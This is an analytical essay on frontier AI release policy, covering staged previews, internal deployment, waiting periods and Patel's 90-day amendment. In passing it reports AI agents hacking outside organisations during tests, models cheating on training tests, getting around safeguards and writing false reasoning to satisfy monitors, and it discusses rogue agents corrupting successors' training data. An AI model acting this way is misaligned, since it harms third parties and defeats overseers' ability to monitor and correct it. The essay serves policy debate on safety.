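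But small steps give people time only if the developer leaves time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart, which is long enough for a company to change its filters but not for a legislature to pass a law.

Developers can also keep learning without releasing anything new. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a developer that waits an extra six months loses much less knowledge than the argument for frequent releases implies, though it would still miss anything specific to the next model.

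### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Business Times, *'Time for trial and error is over'*). He wanted safeguards closer to those used in nuclear power and aviation.

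Robinson argued that looking for problems in use and then improving guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also said OpenAI and other developers worked with far less redundancy than the nuclear industry, although an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

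An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which supports this. But UNIAN reported that OpenAI paused training of its newest models in September after its agents had already behaved in ways it had not predicted, and the method Robinson was criticising includes pausing after a failure.

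Robinson's evidence is less directly about public release. His best-known example, the attack on Hugging Face, was carried out by agents that OpenAI was testing internally. The attack is a good reason to build and test models more carefully, but it doesn't show whether a model that has passed its tests should be released to the public all at once or in stages. A developer could adopt much stricter tests and still release in stages.

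The comparison with nuclear power also depends on someone knowing what the equivalent safeguards would be. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI risk management is too immature for the extensive assessments that nuclear operators carry out, and that research alone could take decades to change this. He recommends that companies adopt preliminary safety commitments and revise them as problems appear. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on how often a company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

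Karnofsky defends the early release of safety practices, not of models. His argument still makes it harder to demand that developers meet the safety standards of nuclear power now. It doesn't rebut the objection that a reactor should stay off if nobody knows how to make it safe.

People in aviation and nuclear engineering learned many of their lessons from disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out. Investigators could study a plane crash and change the next plane. Robinson worries about a failure after which people might no longer be able to make changes.

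### What a month-long preview would catch

A hypothetical example shows which dangers a staged release can reveal. If a chatbot's developer gives a new version to 1% of its 100 million users for 30 days, those one million people account for 30 million user-days.

Multiplying the user-days by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to minus that number, which is the basis for the 3/*n* bound for tests with no failures.

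| How often the failure occurs | Expected cases in the preview | Chance that none occurs | Expected cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 user-days | 300 | Practically zero | 1,000 |
| Once per 10 million | 3 | 5% | 10 |
| Once per 100 million | 0.3 | 74% | 1 |
| Once per 10 billion | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.01, or one every 100 days |

The preview works very well against the most common failure. Even if only one in ten affected users complained, the developer would get about 30 reports. If the developer took ten days to notice and fix the problem, about 100 cases would occur, compared with 10,000 if everyone had received the new version at once.

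A failure that occurs once per 100 million user-days will probably not appear in the preview, but will happen about once a day after full release. This matters little if the chatbot deletes a document that the company can restore, because the developer can repair the fault within a week or so, after perhaps seven people have lost their work for a while. It matters much more if the chatbot gives someone usable instructions for spreading a dangerous virus, because a repair the following week may come too late.

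Adding stages makes rare failures easier to detect. If the developer next gave 10% of users access for another 30 days, that would add 300 million user-days and a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But this method is poorly suited to irreversible harms, because the developer finds them only when they happen. A longer preview does delay the harm. The average wait for the first case is 100 days at 1% access, compared with one day after full release. The delay is much more useful if the developer spends it building better defences than if it only monitors for failures.

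The best defence of staging here is that serious failures may have milder, more common versions. An agent that very occasionally breaks into another company's systems might often try a password it has no permission to use. A small preview could contain hundreds of those attempts, and a developer that investigated them might prevent the break-in. This works only if the developer can see the misconduct, which is becoming less certain now that models sometimes conceal their reasoning.

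The example also assumes that a preview's first users are representative of all users, which they rarely are. The table therefore probably overstates how well a preview reveals deliberate misuse and slow psychological harm.

Staged release works well for problems that are frequent and repairable, which include most of what developers say they learned from previews. For rare and irreversible dangers, developers have to rely mostly on tests designed to provoke them, and on removing the dangerous ability or blocking access to it before anyone outside uses the model.

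### Whether the people at risk have agreed

Developers ask users of a research preview to accept its faults, but the system can also harm other people. A stranger might edit someone's photograph with an image generator, or an agent might send someone a mistaken email, and the people affected have not agreed to the risk. Even users can give only limited consent. They can't know how often the system fails, because finding that out is one of the purposes of the preview.

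Altman answered a version of this objection in an October 2026 interview with POLITICO. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. He said he would not give up broad access even if doing so guaranteed no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad.

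However, he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*, a Romanian report on the interview.

Altman's argument weighs total benefits against total harms, while the objection about consent is about who is harmed. A stranger's faster medical research does not compensate a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam. But restrictions also harm people who never agreed to them. If a delayed model would have helped a doctor make a diagnosis, the delay harms the patient. So requiring everyone's consent is impossible, and a developer will impose some risk or loss on others whatever it decides.

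The exception for catastrophes is a bigger problem for Altman's position. A developer can accept ordinary harms and refuse catastrophic ones only if it can tell, before release, which kind a model will cause. In the example above, a month of use by a million people would probably show no sign of a failure that later occurred every day.

Legal liability can remedy part of the unfairness by making the developer pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that merely complying with AI legislation should not protect them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this passage and agrees, but says that liability is not enough on its own.

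Under Amodei's rule, a bystander would get nothing if the company had taken reasonable care. This is a weakness for previews, because even a careful developer expects some harm while looking for faults it doesn't know about. A stricter rule could make the developer pay for any harm the system causes during a preview, whether or not it was careless. This seems fair, since the company gets the knowledge and most of the revenue. But the rule would make previews more expensive, which might lead some developers to drop the label, and no amount of money could adequately remedy a catastrophe.

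### Who gets the advantage

Restricting access to vetted users reduces the danger to bystanders but gives those users technology their competitors lack. In the same interview, Altman objected to the idea that a single laboratory in San Francisco should hold the technology and decide how to distribute its benefits, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

OpenAI also vets users, and it kept GPT-6 Astra's advanced security capabilities from most of its customers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a company should withhold and for how long, rather than whether it should ever decide who gets a capability. Anthropic replied that its regulatory proposals apply only to the most advanced models, Mediafax reported. It pointed to Amodei's view that rules should slow the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Such rules would help other AI companies, but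 not a business that is refused access while a rival gets it.

Vetted access is easiest to justify in computer security, where one repair can protect many people outside the vetted group. If a company gave 50 law firms or investment funds early use of a much better general model, most of the benefit would stay with those firms and funds. This is a reason for developers to restrict particular capabilities instead of whole models when they can reliably separate those capabilities from the rest of the model.

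Outsiders may eventually catch up anyway, as they did when they replicated GPT-2, but a firm that loses its customers in the meantime doesn't get them back.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public may still be using it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer could use its best model to automate AI research with few outsiders knowing. If the model had aims its developer did not intend, it might pass them on to its successors. Even a model without such aims could help one company become extremely powerful before the public or the government noticed.

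*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public. Some of those models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

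Mills gives two technical reasons for concern. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on their training tests, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a false account that satisfies a monitor.

The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a journalist. Still, two dozen is a lot, and both technical problems fit what OpenAI has published about its recent models. It is less clear how many of the sources' colleagues agree with them.

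Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility started in training and covered its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic is right that a model kept internal can still be dangerous, but its answer raises the question of what a company should have to do before using a model it considers too risky to sell.

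The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that internal systems can harm outsiders. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model got into another company's systems during a misconfigured security test. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a test in May, which Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*.

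These were mostly tests of hacking ability, so they don't measure how often a model writing ordinary research code would attack anyone. But they show that an internal model can reach other people's computers, and that the public may hear about it months later. By contrast, users noticed almost immediately when GPT-4o began flattering them.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

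Amodei's second essay proposed a legal limit on how quickly a company can use a new model to improve its successor, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes it as a range. At one end, AI models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor builds another. He thinks AI can't yet build successors this way but may be able to soon.

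*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full a proposal that would bar a company, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. Parekh also lists a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. These two steps can widen the gap that worries Apollo, because Anthropic's rule would let it use a new model to develop a better one after 14 days,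 while the public might wait much longer for either. But Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, so it has not simply shifted the risk from public release to internal use.

The waiting period would slow progress less than it might appear. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the estimated delays are two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which would tend to raise the estimates.

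In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The two estimates share a forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

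Even a short delay before release can be useful, provided the developer learns something during it. A rule that only prohibits certain model behavior lets the developer decide whether to use the delay this way.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule with more to say about the waiting time. The developer would file a fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage. The period might have to grow because problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents can take longer to appear.

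### Patel's amendment

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, proposes that developers may not use a model to help build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. A developer could take as long as it needed to prepare the release, and the public version could block weapons work and even refuse to help with advanced AI research. But Anthropic, for example, could not use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

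Patel argues that letting a model build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it to the public. If a company can't trust its safeguards to stop a customer from making a biological weapon, it should trust them even less to monitor a model that is building a more powerful one. A rogue group of agents inside a data centre could corrupt the training data for future models or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. He therefore considers the problems a company must solve before public release a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

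Without such a rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. When progress is faster, a three-month-old model is further behind. Preparing a public release also takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as designing an interface, building filters and training the model to make slides. As models begin to replace office workers, each release may provoke a stronger public reaction, which a company can avoid by keeping the model to itself.

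The commercial reasons to release may also weaken. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage of Patel's essay that cites a leaked investor letter. The letter estimated that Anthropic's own use made up about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. If these outside estimates are roughly right, Anthropic is already one of its own largest customers. But its other customers provide revenue and help justify its stock-market value, so it has strong reasons to keep serving them for now.

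### Whether public use is the lesser risk

Patel's claim is most convincing when the danger comes from the model itself. A public chatbot normally runs behind an interface with no access to the developer's weights or training systems, and a fault affects the people using that version. An agent doing AI research may have access to the code and data used to make the next model. If it damages either without anyone noticing, every later model could inherit the fault. Keeping such an agent in-house doesn't reduce this danger, and may increase it because fewer people are examining it.

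The claim that the problems of public release are simply a subset of the internal ones is much weaker when the danger comes from users. A model could follow instructions faithfully and still be easy to jailbreak. If it could also explain how to make a biological weapon, releasing it to 100 million people would be extremely dangerous, while giving it to a few hundred supervised researchers might not be. The company would need excellent filters for the first group and mostly ordinary personnel and security checks for the second.

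Monitoring is also easier inside the company in some ways. The developer can record every action, cut the agents off from the internet and stop all work for a day without disappointing customers. A monitor that raises too many false alarms for a public service might be usable on a few thousand internal tasks. Patel is right that a monitor that misses obvious weapons work should not be trusted with anything harder, but missing some attempts among billions of messages doesn't prove that a monitor would fail in a controlled laboratory.

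Whether internal use or public release is riskier therefore depends on the model. A model with dangerous knowledge and limited independence is probably safer in-house. But one that can do long research projects by itself, and sometimes exceeds its permissions, may be safer with customers who give it small tasks than with a team that lets it work on its successor.

Ninety days of public use would also provide less evidence than Patel hopes. With 100 million users, it would produce 9 billion user-days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once per 3 billion user-days. But if the public version refused advanced AI research, as Patel would allow, none of that use would involve the task the company wanted to approve the model for. A model that behaved well when answering customers' questions might still behave badly when it had a chance to influence its successor. AdamYedidia,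 who found most of the essay convincing, also doubted that a public period without incidents would show that a model was safe to use for such research.

The amendment would also tempt a company in a race to release its model before the safeguards were ready, since the 90 days would start at release. Government review could limit this, and if the government blocked the public release, the company would automatically be barred from using the model to build the next one. The total delay would also be longer than under Amodei's proposal, because the company would need time to prepare a public version before the 90 days began.

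The clearest benefit of staged release is that outsiders would know roughly how capable the models are that companies use to build the next generation. Patel hopes this would also calm the competition between developers, although in the race model such knowledge can sometimes make rivals less careful. Customers could test a company's claims, and governments would have less reason to rely on leaks. Outside evaluators working within the companies could provide some of this information without exposing the public to a dangerous model. But thezvi reports that companies have so far given their evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

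A law could combine the approaches by requiring independent testing before a company used a model to improve its successor. The testers would examine how the model behaved on that kind of work, with the developer's real permissions and tools. Models whose main danger was their own behaviour would also have to be released publicly, while vetted access could replace public release for those with dangerous knowledge. Someone would have to decide which category each model belonged to, and the most capable models may well belong to both.

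Some critics want to stop development. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and Representative Greg Casar has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.
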